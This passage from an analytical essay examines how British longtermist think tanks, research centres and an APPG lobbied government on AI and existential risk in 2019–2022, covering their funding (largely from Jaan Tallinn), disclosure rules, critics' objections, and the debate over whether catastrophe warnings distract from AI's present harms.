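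Haydn Belfield, who contributed to *Future Proof*, had been senior parliamentary researcher to a Labour MP in the shadow cabinet, according to the *Haydn Belfield* page of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP). The Centre puts academics in touch with officials. Labour contacts were of little immediate use because the Conservatives were in power until 2024, but they meant the network did not depend on one party.

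Hiring moved expertise from the universities to the think tank CLTR. Jess Whittlestone worked on the AI chapter of *Future Proof* at CSER and joined CLTR in 2022, where she became Head of AI Policy. In the announcement, copied on Longterm Wiki, she praised CLTR for "turning academic expertise into real policy impact". Rios Rojas and colleagues had noticed that applications for academic jobs and fellowships usually have a section for peer-reviewed papers but none for policy work. Her move to CLTR solved this problem. CLTR had begun by introducing officials to outside experts, and could now send experts from its own staff.

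### Advising in private

Academics who advise a government rarely have a contract or a title. An official or special adviser asks to talk, and may ask again if the conversation goes well. The *Toby Ord* page on Edge, a website where scientists and other thinkers publish essays, lists the Prime Minister's Office, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science among the bodies Ord has advised, along with the World Bank and the US National Intelligence Council. It gives no dates or subjects for this advice.

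The Future of Humanity Institute described one such meeting between Ord and a special adviser at 10 Downing Street. They discussed the risks of future technologies and the institutions that might manage research on them. Its note is undated and may well describe an earlier government, since Ord and Belfield were already meeting officials and political advisers years before CLTR existed. The note shows that Ord had access to Downing Street at some point, but not that he went there during this period or that anyone acted on what he said.

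A better-documented case comes from the summer of 2021, when the Cabinet Office was gathering evidence for its resilience strategy. According to CSER (2022), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER met Penny Mordaunt, then a minister in the department, and the head of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which compiled the government's risk assessment, to discuss resilience to extreme risks. CSER did not report what either of them did afterwards.

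Workshops let officials ask basic questions and try out half-formed ideas without committing their departments. The list of achievements in Rios Rojas and colleagues' study includes threat-assessment workshops that the Cabinet Office organised. In early 2022, CSER (2022) held a workshop on future risks from military uses of AI. The list also credits CSER's advice with "establishing a UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation". This is a much larger claim than attending a workshop, and the study offers no evidence for it.

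Advocates can also brief the government in more detail by commenting on its drafts. In 2024, CLTR reported on its *Our Work* page that much of its work consisted of workshops, briefings and reports for the government, and that it had recently sent the Cabinet Office six commentaries on draft assessments of chronic risks, which are long-running problems rather than sudden emergencies. Commenting on a draft is probably the most direct way for an outsider to change a government document, and among the hardest for anyone else to trace, because the public sees only the final version. This example is from two years after the period, and CLTR may not have had the same access in 2021.

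### Writing to government in public

Anyone can answer a consultation or send evidence to a select committee without knowing an official. Eight CSER researchers responded to the Cabinet Office's call for evidence on its resilience strategy on 27 September 2021 (Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021), *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*). One of them, Ó hÉigeartaigh, had also signed the joint paper with Ord and Mercer on the same strategy, so the two responses came from the same network. CSER says the government had already highlighted its work in the call for evidence. That would be stronger evidence than a meeting, because it would show that the officials drafting the document knew the work, though not that they agreed with it.

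Ord made his evidence to the House of Lords easy to use. He told the committee which of its numbered questions his proposal answered, kept the summary to one page and put the detailed argument in two annexes. CLTR began responding regularly to government and parliamentary consultations after Whittlestone arrived. Between August and December 2022, it sent evidence to a government review of computing power and to two Commons committees, and published her reply to the Office for AI's plans for regulation.

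Few people in Whitehall had heard of a think tank founded in 2019, and endorsements helped with this. The advocates had support from Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Pauline Neville-Jones, a former Conservative security minister. They were also supported by Oliver Letwin, who had handled resilience as a Cabinet Office minister and had written a book about the collapse of the electricity and communications networks. Former ministers can get a report read, but they no longer make the decisions. Martin Rees was a supporter too, but hardly independent, since he had co-founded CSER. He sat on the Lords committee to which Ord and CSER sent their evidence.

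CSER wrote that *Future Proof* had been well received "at the highest levels" but did not say by whom, so the remark is best read as a sign that the advocates were pleased with the reaction.

Press coverage was friendly but fairly sparse. Tom Chivers, who covered the launch for UnHerd, had already written a book about people who worry about AI, and he called Ord's book "marvellous". Belfield co-wrote a comment piece for the launch, and Prospect profiled Dannreuther eighteen months later. Broadcasters and newspapers also quoted CSER's researchers, though in early 2022 they often wanted comment on the invasion of Ukraine. Such articles may make a minister's office more willing to take a call, but they put little pressure on anyone.

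Advocates often could not tell whether their work had succeeded. One, whose account appears on the EA Forum Podcast (2024), wrote a paper and spoke to politicians and officials in the months before the Integrated Review, urging the government to rethink how it assessed risks. The government promised in the review to do so. The advocate found little evidence that anyone else had been asking for this, but thought it "hard to know" how much the lobbying had mattered. Officials might well have reached the same conclusion on their own during the pandemic.

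### Dominic Cummings

The most powerful person in government with a known interest in AGI was Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser from July 2019 until November 2020. In March 2019, before he took the job, he discussed the alignment problem in a long blog post, *On the referendum #31* (Cummings 2019), quoting Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the problem, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher. He worried that the usual way of making software secure, letting many outsiders look for its faults, might not work for AGI if people had to get it right on the first try. He called himself "extremely non-expert" and included the view of two physicists that AGI was more likely to be 50 to 80 years away than 20.

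Cummings, however, did not believe in the advocates' method. He thought that technical people overestimated prime ministers, greatly exaggerated the power of rational argument to change minds, and wrongly assumed that there must be a group of very clever people at the top working on the most dangerous problems. In his view, normal politics would not be enough to reduce the risks from nuclear weapons, biology and AI. It would take a "weird alliance" of technical people, political renegades and the public to surround the insiders and force them to act.

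Some effective altruists saw Cummings's arrival as an opportunity. When he advertised for unusual recruits, a post on the EA Forum, *Opportunity to work in Downing Street and influence UK*, encouraged readers to apply and pointed to his blog as proof that he was open to ideas about existential risk. The post shows that people in the movement wanted to work for him, but not that he hired any of them.

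Cummings's tie to effective altruism looks weak. Tiratelli wrote that Cummings had described himself in 2016 as an "advocate" of the movement. According to the EA Forum discussion, that description comes from a 2016 article about him. The article also reported that he wanted to mothball a government department, apparently the one that gave overseas aid, where Mercer and Dannreuther had worked.

In his witness statement to the Covid inquiry, Cummings (2023) said that his work in Number 10 had included the Integrated Review, defence procurement and the civil service. He took AGI seriously, and the review was the document that the advocates most wanted to influence in 2020. The statement does not show that he put anything about AI into the review, which the government published four months after he left.

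In June 2021, the month *Future Proof* came out, Cummings told paying subscribers to his website that AGI should be "a massive focus of government thinking" but was not, although he had pushed for it in Downing Street. He said nothing of the kind would get serious attention there until Johnson had gone. The Journal's *Dominic Cummings steps up criticism of Boris Johnson’s suitability for office* reported the remarks as part of a feud. Cummings had reason to make Johnson look frivolous, but he also had reason to exaggerate his own influence, and instead he reported that he had failed. His remarks were about Number 10, so they don't show whether officials elsewhere changed the wording of particular documents.

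### Johnson's speech to the United Nations

The link between Ord and Johnson is easier to check because Johnson named him. On 22 September 2021, Johnson told the UN General Assembly that the average mammal species lasts about a million years and that humanity has used up about 200,000 of them (*PM speech at the UN General Assembly*). Scaled to a life of eighty years, that makes us sixteen. He then quoted "the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord" as saying that we are "just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble". Ord makes this comparison, with the same ages, in *The Precipice*.

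The speech drew on Ord, so somebody in Number 10 had read at least that passage. Tiratelli mentions rumours that Johnson read an important effective altruist text while Prime Minister. The speech makes those rumours a little more believable, though a speechwriter could just as easily have found the line.

Johnson used the comparison to argue for cutting carbon emissions. The speech was about the coming climate summit in Glasgow, and he asked other countries for commitments on "coal, cars, cash and trees". He mentioned AI once, as a technology that could help produce food. His government published its National AI Strategy the same day, but he did not mention it. Ord thought climate change was far less likely than AI to cause an existential catastrophe.

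## The objection that a small, privately funded group had too much access

Private briefings suited the advocates and the officials they advised, but left everyone else unsure who was advising the government and who was paying for the advice. Critics objected that a few rich donors had funded a think tank, university research centres, a parliamentary group and a careers service for civil servants, and that all of them promoted a philosophy few voters had heard of. An official who consulted three of these organisations might conclude that independent experts agreed, without knowing that the experts shared a funder and often colleagues. Someone who thought the advocates were right about AI could still accept this objection, because it concerns who has access to officials.

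All the press criticism dates from 2023 or later. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, which wiped out the fortune of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been one of effective altruism's biggest funders. The collapse gave journalists a reason to ask where else the movement's money had gone.

### What the critics reported

Tiratelli's April 2023 article for the left-wing outlet Novara Media deals most directly with 2019–2022. He put donations to the APPG for Future Generations at £242,000, which he said made it one of the twenty richest groups of its kind. He named Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, among the donors. He put CLTR's funding at over £2 million a year, much of it from Tallinn and the American author Sam Harris, and reported that Moskovitz had recently given FHI $13 million.

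Tiratelli cited only one source, an unnamed person in the Cabinet Office, for his charge of a "revolving door" between the research centres and the civil service. There is better evidence of people leaving Whitehall than of people entering it, since Mercer, Dannreuther and Hilton had all been officials before they became advocates. CLTR helped experts find posts in government, but Tiratelli named nobody who had taken one.

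The movement's funders wanted to reach civil servants. According to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), a report on one round of grants, its Infrastructure Fund paid $17,411 towards workshops at the Dutch foreign ministry, and the ministry covered the rest of the cost. The fund manager thought this was a fairly cheap way to introduce the movement's ideas to "a valuable audience". No comparable document describes such workshops in Whitehall, but the same reasoning would apply there.

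In Tiratelli's clearest example of secrecy, a new organisation called Labour for the Long Term gave £30,000 in 2022 to Wes Streeting, then the opposition's health spokesman, to pay for a policy adviser. It would not name its donors, saying only that they were Labour supporters giving in a personal capacity, and it denied any alignment with longtermism or EA. The donation had little to do with AI or with the government of the day.

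Tiratelli thought most of the movement's causes worthwhile, and since 2014 he had followed its advice to give away a tenth of his income. He mainly complained that it kept choosing market-friendly policies, such as looser planning rules to solve the housing crisis, and that it flattered billionaires who liked to think of themselves as engineers solving the world's problems.

Reports later in 2023 were mostly about other people. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* summarised Laurie Clarke's investigation for Politico, published that September, as concerning the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Rishi Sunak's AI plans. Sunak became Prime Minister in late October 2022, so nearly all of this falls outside the period. The Byline Times article, from October 2023, examined the taskforce that Sunak's government had set up that year to study the most advanced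 AI models. It drew on research by The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, which also published its findings as *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023).

Byline Times reported that several people around the taskforce had financial or personal ties to AI companies or to EA. Matt Clifford, vice-chair of its advisory board, had co-founded an investment firm whose backers included Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's grant-making organisation. The article names neither CLTR nor the APPG. The detail most relevant to access to government in 2019–2022 is that Hassabis, whom Cummings had brought in, attended a meeting of SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group on Covid.

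Tallinn links the later story to the earlier one. Byline Times reported that David Krueger, a researcher on the taskforce, had "personally received" about $2.3 million from EA bodies. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1 million that Tallinn intended to give to Krueger's research group at Cambridge, in the same round that supported CLTR. If the $2.3 million includes this grant, "personally" is misleading, since the money was for a research group. The fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) records that Tallinn's largest grant in that round, $2.18 million, went to Christiano's Alignment Research Center. The government later worked with that centre on its AI summit.

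Criticism also came from the libertarian right. In December 2023, spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* argued that fringe subcultures, including longtermism, would have stayed obscure without huge sums from rich backers, and that "the weirdos have captured Westminster". Its evidence came from after ChatGPT's release: the government's alarm about AI in June 2023 and the summit that November. So only Tiratelli made a case against the network that lobbied before ChatGPT, and his case depends heavily on the network's funding.

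### Where the money came from

The best public record comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for Tallinn and a few other donors. Several advisers score each application, and a formula turns their scores into suggested amounts, which the donors can adjust. The first round of 2021 had six advisers, two of them anonymous. The fund designed the process to favour projects that at least one adviser was excited about, so an organisation could get a large grant without broad agreement among the advisers.

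The fund names the donor behind each grant in its announcements. The table shows Tallinn's recommended grants to the five organisations in three consecutive rounds, using the 2021 announcement above, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), and its list for the next year (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2022). The fund warned that a few of these grants might fall through.

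| Recipient | First half of 2021 | Second half of 2021 | First half of 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLTR | $1,013,000 | $885,000 | $908,000 | $2,806,000 |
| GovAI | – | $591,000 | – | $591,000 |
| FHI | $478,000 | – | – | $478,000 |
| CSER | $182,000 | – | – | $182,000 |
| APPG for Future Generations | $171,000 | – | – | $171,000 |
| **All five** | **$1,844,000** | **$1,476,000** | **$908,000** | **$4,228,000** |

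The FHI money and $37,000 of the CSER money went through an American charity that supports university research groups. Another donor, Jed McCaleb, gave FHI and GovAI $17,000 each.

Tallinn therefore supported all five organisations within eighteen months. These were small grants for him. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the three rounds distributed $27.4 million, mostly Tallinn's money, and the five organisations received about 15% of it. His money mattered much more to CLTR. He provided 95% of its 2021 funding for which funders published an amount, and EA Funds provided the other 5%, which was $100,000.

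When EA Funds made that grant in April 2021, it said that CLTR seemed to have succeeded in connecting with researchers and policymakers and was beginning to see results. The fund manager's main worry was that longtermist research might not produce enough specific recommendations for CLTR to pass on. Critics could cite this as evidence that a donor was paying for connections to government while unsure how much there was to say. *Future Proof*, which came out two months later with a long list of costed proposals, partly answered that worry.

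The two figures for the APPG's funding agree to within about 5%. The EA Forum lists over $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022 and over $60,000 from EA Funds, about £230,000 in total at the exchange rates of the time, while Tiratelli gives £242,000. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* also lists the group, but this may refer to the same money, because Tallinn's 2021 grant passed through Founders for Good, the charity that runs Founders Pledge.

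Moskovitz's part is harder to confirm. His organisation is not one of the two funders the APPG named, so any money from him must have come through one of those funders or as an unlisted gift.

The EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* entry lists over $2.8 million in grants to CLTR from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022, which matches the table. That total covers three rounds, so it does not support Tiratelli's figure of over £2 million a year. Including the EA Funds grant, published grants for 2021 total about £1.45 million. That is almost exactly $2 million, so someone may have confused the two currencies.

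Tiratelli may also have had 2022 in mind. In its annual report for that year, CLTR mentioned over £1 million from an unnamed private foundation and $100,000 from the Powoki Foundation, a smaller funder concerned with biotechnology and AI. If all of that arrived in 2022, it and Tallinn's grant would total just over £1.8 million, and a gift from Harris could have taken the total past £2 million. CLTR's accounts might not settle this, because small companies need not publish an income statement. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn also co-founded, lists a further grant of $769,000 in *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)*, but that grant may belong to a later year.

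The donors and their advisers overlapped as well. Besides his direct grants, Tallinn gave the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the APPG's two named funders, $675,000 and then $1,417,000 in 2021. These gifts did not pay for the fund's grant to the APPG, which was made in 2019. But by 2021, listing the two funders as independent sources of support would have counted Tallinn twice. Oliver Habryka, who advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund in both of its 2021 rounds, was also one of the managers who wrote the Long-Term Future Fund's grant report that year (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, in *July 2021*).

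### What the rules made public

Because the advocates were arguing for their own organisations, they did not have to join Britain's register of lobbyists. The Lobbying Act of 2014 requires only consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of paying clients to register. DeepMind's own staff did not have to register either. The Act also does not cover contact with special advisers or the officials who draft documents, the people the advocates most wanted to reach.

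Every quarter, departments publish lists of the meetings that ministers and permanent secretaries (the civil servants who run departments) hold with outside organisations, briefly stating the purpose of each. From 2019 to 2022, they did not have to list other officials' meetings, and for special advisers they listed only meetings with senior people in the media. The rules covered Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2021 meeting with Penny Mordaunt because she was a minister, but would not have applied if he had met only the head of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat.

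Much could happen outside these lists. In February 2021, for example, the APPG held an online launch for a paper by Hilton on how the government manages risk. According to *APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021* (Brian and Hilton, 2021), the audience included fourteen peers, eight MPs and two senior civil servants who worked on the subject. A government minister also attended, but as an ordinary MP, and departments do not list what ministers do in that capacity.

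Brian and Hilton also reported that Cabinet Office staff had said in a private email in November 2020 that the government would review its method of assessing national risks. The public learned of this four months later, when the Integrated Review came out. Anyone requesting the email under the Freedom of Information Act before then would have had to guess that it existed, and officials can refuse to release material about policies still in development.

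Parliament's own register came closer to what the critics wanted. An APPG had to declare money or help in kind worth more than £1,500 in a year from one source, and a group that received more than £12,500 had to produce a statement of income and spending. Examples from 2025 in mySociety's *APPG Register Changes*, which tracks edits to the register, give the source, some dates, a phrase such as "Joint Secretariat" and a value within a £1,500 band.

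An official who looked up the APPG could therefore find out where its money came from. To learn that Tallinn also supported CLTR, the official would have had to check the website of an American grant programme and know that CLTR's legal name was Alpenglow Group Limited. No British rule required anyone to connect the two facts, and a full list of meetings would not have done so either. The critics were right that someone could comply with every rule and still leave officials unaware that the advocates shared a funder.

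### How open the advocates were

The APPG can fairly reply that it disclosed more than it had to. Brian and Hilton named both funders and published their costs of £63,500 for thirteen months, which paid for the equivalent of 1.7 full-time staff. They also gave their own salaries, £32,000 and £35,000 a year for full-time work, and admitted meeting only 59% of their targets, against a goal of 80%. The APPG for Future Generations (2020) had published a similar report on the previous year. Hilton returned to the subject in 2025 in his *APPG for Future Generations past impact review*.

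These reports appeared on the EA Forum, where most readers were supporters, and one stated purpose was to show funders what their money had achieved. That does not make them less honest, and a journalist could easily find them, but an MP invited to an APPG event had no particular reason to look on the forum.

Brian and Hilton also wrote that the APPG for Future Generations was "not a lobby group", a phrase from the group's own strategy. That is hard to accept in the ordinary sense of the words. They estimated that staff spent 35% of their time on campaigns. Staff drafted an MP's speaking notes for a debate, wrote newspaper articles for a Conservative MP and a peer, and set targets for changing government policy. Most of this was for a bill on the wellbeing of future generations, and little of it concerned AI. Westminster staff routinely write speeches and articles for politicians, but these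 writers worked for donors with their own priorities, and newspaper readers would not have known that.

The overlapping jobs could make it hard to tell where an idea came from, as with the February 2021 paper. The Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research. Hilton and Baylon, who were also the APPG's staff, carried it out as affiliates of CSER. A Conservative and a Labour MP wrote forewords, and the APPG launched the paper in Parliament. A reader could reasonably take it for Cambridge research with cross-party support, and would be right, but would not see that one privately funded group had arranged all of it.

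CLTR disclosed less than the APPG. Its 2022 report did not name its largest funder other than Tallinn, describing it as a private foundation interested in impact investing and in helping poorer countries. Policy Connect, a think tank that runs several APPGs, goes further. Under its *Code of Governance*, it declares its funding on its website and in its accounts as well as on Parliament's register.

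EA Funds also offered to make anonymous grants, and to pass applicants who did not want publicity to private donors who would not need to report anything. By the second half of 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund had made public reports on its grants optional, according to Bergal and colleagues. There may have been good reasons for this, such as protecting individuals who received small personal grants. The published figures are therefore a minimum, and a grant missing from the lists may still have been made.

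### Compared with think tanks and AI companies

Tiratelli compared CLTR with the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a well-known left-wing think tank that raised £2.7 million in 2021, to show how rich CLTR was. A defender could reply that if CLTR had less money than IPPR, it was an ordinary think tank by size, and nobody finds it sinister that IPPR talks to ministers. Judging by the published grants, CLTR had about half of IPPR's income in 2021, so this defence is stronger than it would be on Tiratelli's own numbers. The APPG was smaller still. If Tiratelli was right that it was among the twenty richest such groups, that mostly shows how little money the others had.

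The comparison is less helpful to CLTR in other respects. IPPR has to spread its money across economics, health, migration and much else, while CLTR concentrated on AI, biological threats and risk management, where few other groups were competing for officials' attention. Critics also objected to one donor supporting several apparently separate bodies, which a comparison of annual incomes does not address.

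Another reply is that AI companies had far more access than any longtermist. Dunn (2026) gives much evidence for this in *The silent coup*, a New Statesman investigation based on dozens of interviews, though he never mentions CLTR or the other groups. In early 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, played Sunak, then Prime Minister, a convincing fake of his own voice. In November 2024 Hassabis addressed Keir Starmer's cabinet, and several of those present came to see AI as the solution to their problems. Dunn found 60 members of the House of Lords with a declarable interest in an AI company, and more than £476 million in government contracts for consultancy on AI. Sunak has since taken advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic.

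Almost all of this happened after 2022, as did most of the critics' examples. In May 2023 Sunak and his technology secretary met the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Punching Up's *The AI White Paper Explained* (2023). The record for the earlier years is much thinner. It includes Hassabis's attendance at SAGE, which was about Covid. Dunn adds that Cummings wore an OpenAI T-shirt on his first day in Number 10, in July 2019, which shows his interest in the company but not that it had access to him. The claim that companies had more access than the advocates is well supported for 2023 onwards, but only plausible for 2019–2022.

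Dunn also recounts that James Phillips, a neuroscientist whom Cummings had recruited, met a group of MPs in 2021 to warn them that AI models could carry somebody else's politics. One of them asked, "What's AI?" When MPs knew so little about the subject, a couple of well-informed people with time to write briefings could have a lot of influence, whatever their budget. Critics could reasonably worry about this, since hardly anyone was there to argue back, but the advocates could answer that they had not pushed anybody aside and that no one else would have taken up the subject.

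The reply about companies also depends on the advocates being separate from the companies, which was only partly true. Leung worked at OpenAI while she was on CLTR's board, and Dafoe moved from GovAI to DeepMind. Tallinn, CLTR's main donor, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, so he stood to gain from the success of an AI company, though none of the proposals in *Future Proof* favoured Anthropic.

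The companies did not agree among themselves either. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, had complained that Sunak's emphasis on safety was "putting people off AI". Byline Times suspected that other firms favoured warnings of catastrophe because these helped them distract attention from present harms and keep out competitors.

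## The objection that long-term AI risk was the wrong priority

Before Byline Times raised this suspicion, researchers in AI ethics had argued for years that talk of catastrophe distracts people from the biased decisions, surveillance and lost jobs that AI already causes. Cremer of FHI and Kemp of CSER made a different objection from within the advocates' own circle in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They agreed that global catastrophes deserved study, but thought that the field relied on a philosophy few people shared and might end up justifying dangerous policies.

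### The distraction argument

The dispute over whether to focus on near-term or long-term AI was already familiar when CLTR opened. Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, had called the focus on superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", a remark Baum (2016) quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2018) described a field split between "presentists" and "futurists".

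It is hard to find a British digital rights group that made this objection to CLTR or its allies between 2019 and 2022. Much of the lobbying was private, so they may not have known about it. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), which reports interviews with experts about the stories people tell about AI, contains the nearest example from the period. One humanities scholar said that the wonderful stories in books such as Bostrom's make AGI easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean AGI is the greatest risk.

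The objection became much more common after ChatGPT. A 2023 Nature editorial told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) reports that a House of Lords committee later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though the committee added that nobody could rule out catastrophic risks.

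AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated systems, has made the most developed version of this argument. In its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) said that they took long-term risks seriously but objected to treating AGI as inevitable, because governments then ask how to align it with human values and stop asking which kinds of AI people want and who should build them.

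They also objected to the arithmetic of longtermism, which multiplies a small probability by an enormous number of future people. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10^16 (ten million billion) future people if humanity never leaves Earth. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would then be worth ten billion expected lives, more than the number of people alive today. No harm to living people could outweigh that, even if the one in a million were a guess. Loi and colleagues think such calculations look neutral but favour whatever is easy to count, and so leave out dignity and rights.

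Critics argued that companies lose nothing by warning of catastrophe, because the warnings do them no harm if AI stays under control, and profits no longer matter if it doesn't. Meanwhile, the critics said, companies can fund safety research and look responsible without answering for the harm they are doing now.

The criticism of the arithmetic mostly doesn't apply to the British advocates. *Future Proof* argued from the cost of Covid, and it counted discrimination and mass unemployment among the risks of AI. The point about companies fits better, since nothing in the report would have bound a firm developing civilian AI. But Hilton's plan for an AI regulator shows that worrying about catastrophe can also lead to proposals that don't suit companies.

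AlgorithmWatch's evidence is mostly American or later than 2022. It includes OpenAI's safety grants, $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety research, and a fellow whom Open Philanthropy placed in a US senator's office in 2022. Its British example, the Alignment Project, is backed by the AI Security Institute, so it also dates from after 2022. None of this shows that a British project on bias or surveillance lost money or staff because of concern about AGI.

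*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the distraction argument into causal steps and doubts each of them. For example, talk of extinction would have to increase hype and investment, and the extra investment would then have to take attention from present harms. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the AI boom, which may itself have caused the talk of extinction. The order was a little different in Britain, where the advocates were warning ministers well before ChatGPT. Still, it would be odd to blame them for a boom that began at the end of 2022, after they had been lobbying for three years.

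### The reply from Cambridge and Oxford

Some of the advocates had already tried to end the dispute. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was then executive director of CSER, argued that it was a mistake to see the two sets of problems as unconnected. They wrote that people worried about the distant future should care about current AI policy, because research directions, rules and collaborations that begin now could affect long-term outcomes. People working on privacy or bias could in turn use the long-term camp's forecasting and contingency planning.

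Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went further and questioned the labels. Prunkl was at FHI and Whittlestone at Cambridge, a year before she worked on the AI chapter of *Future Proof*. They found that people used "near-term" and "long-term" to mix up four questions:

- **Capabilities:** does the work concern today's AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** does it concern effects on society now or far in the future?
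- **Certainty:** are the problems well understood or speculative?
- **Extremity:** does the work give priority to the largest harms?

Near-term technology could have long-term effects. For example, today's algorithms might make inequality permanent. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected such cases, and they focused most of their own work on them.

Their example of the confusion is a dispute between Bostrom and the AI researcher Oren Etzioni. Etzioni used a survey of experts to argue that superhuman AI was a long way off and therefore no threat to humanity, but Bostrom's argument did not assume it was close. The two actually disagreed about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet.

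Others have since connected the two kinds of harm. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social damage AI does now could make other existential risks worse. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommends studying the next five to fifteen years, because work on present harms tends to start only after something has gone wrong and work on human-level AI is too abstract to guide decisions today.

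Some remedies clearly address both present harms and long-term risks. *Future Proof* asked for officials who can test whether an AI system does what its maker promised. Such officials are useful against a biased policing tool and would be useful against a more dangerous system. The same argument is harder to make for research on aligning machines that nobody has built yet, or for helping people whom today's systems have wrongly refused a benefit, which does little to prevent extinction.

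Loi and colleagues accept that the two kinds of work could in theory help each other. They think this "breaks down" once one side holds that preventing extinction matters categorically more than anything else, because that side can then never give way. This is a good answer to a strict longtermist, but less so to Whittlestone, who didn't argue that way. Prunkl and Whittlestone also recognised that some of the disagreement is moral and that clarification won't resolve it. Someone who believes in helping the worst-off first will probably work on fairness however the two kinds of work are connected.

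People may not need to settle this dispute to agree on policy. *Bridging the gap* proposes an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from law in which people support the same measure for different reasons. This works for measures both sides want, but not for dividing a fixed budget between measures that each have only one side's support.

### Testing the argument on the public

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people care less about AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, all run in 2024. The researchers divided participants into four groups. Three groups read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about either AI's threat to humanity's existence, its immediate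 harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how big the impact would be. The table covers only immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, and compares the ratings of people who had read the existential headlines with those of the control group. If the distraction argument held for individuals, the numbers should be negative.

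| Study | Participants | Capability (1–5 scale) | Likelihood (1–10 scale) | Impact (1–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 US | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | – | – |
| May 2024 | 1,500 UK, 1,500 US | – | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) |
| June 2024 | 4,800 US | +0.12 (p = 0.22) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The p-values estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they were testing many hypotheses at once.

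Only one number is negative, and it just misses the usual 0.05 threshold. It comes from the only study with British participants, and the published result combines them with the Americans, so we can't tell whether the British reacted differently. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third study partly to check their earlier results, and the drop did not reappear, but they recruited only Americans for it. I would not make much of this, but the evidence is weaker for Britain than for the United States.

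The headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, so participants had evidently absorbed them. In the third study, every group still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

These results count against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which a person who hears about extinction stops caring about bias. They provide very little evidence about Whitehall, because participants read a few headlines once and answered a survey, whereas an official might hear the same message from several trusted advisers over two years. A participant can also rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a minister with money for one new team has to choose between them.

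*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence about individuals and leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also reports an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can cause documented harms to be overlooked. Testing that for Britain would require comparing what the government spent and whom it hired for each kind of problem, before and after officials began listening to the advocates. If *Future Proof* was right about what officials discussed in 2021, the critics' concerns started with the larger share of attention, though not necessarily of money.

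In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a former academic director of CSER responds to the Nature editorial by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. The experiments suggest that the public can care about both, but they don't show whether a small government unit can work on both well.

### Criticism from inside the field

Cremer and Kemp used the term "techno-utopian approach" for the ideas behind the field's best-known work, including Bostrom's papers and Ord's *The Precipice*. They described it as a combination of three views. Transhumanism is the view that it would be valuable for people to become, or give rise to, enhanced posthuman beings. Total utilitarianism is the view that the right thing to do is whatever creates the most wellbeing overall, including by bringing more happy people into existence. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the distant future can matter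 most when choosing what to do now.

They argued that these beliefs were built into the definition of existential risk. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe included a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", meaning roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. Most people would probably find it strange that this definition puts a humanity that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology in the same category as one wiped out by nuclear war.

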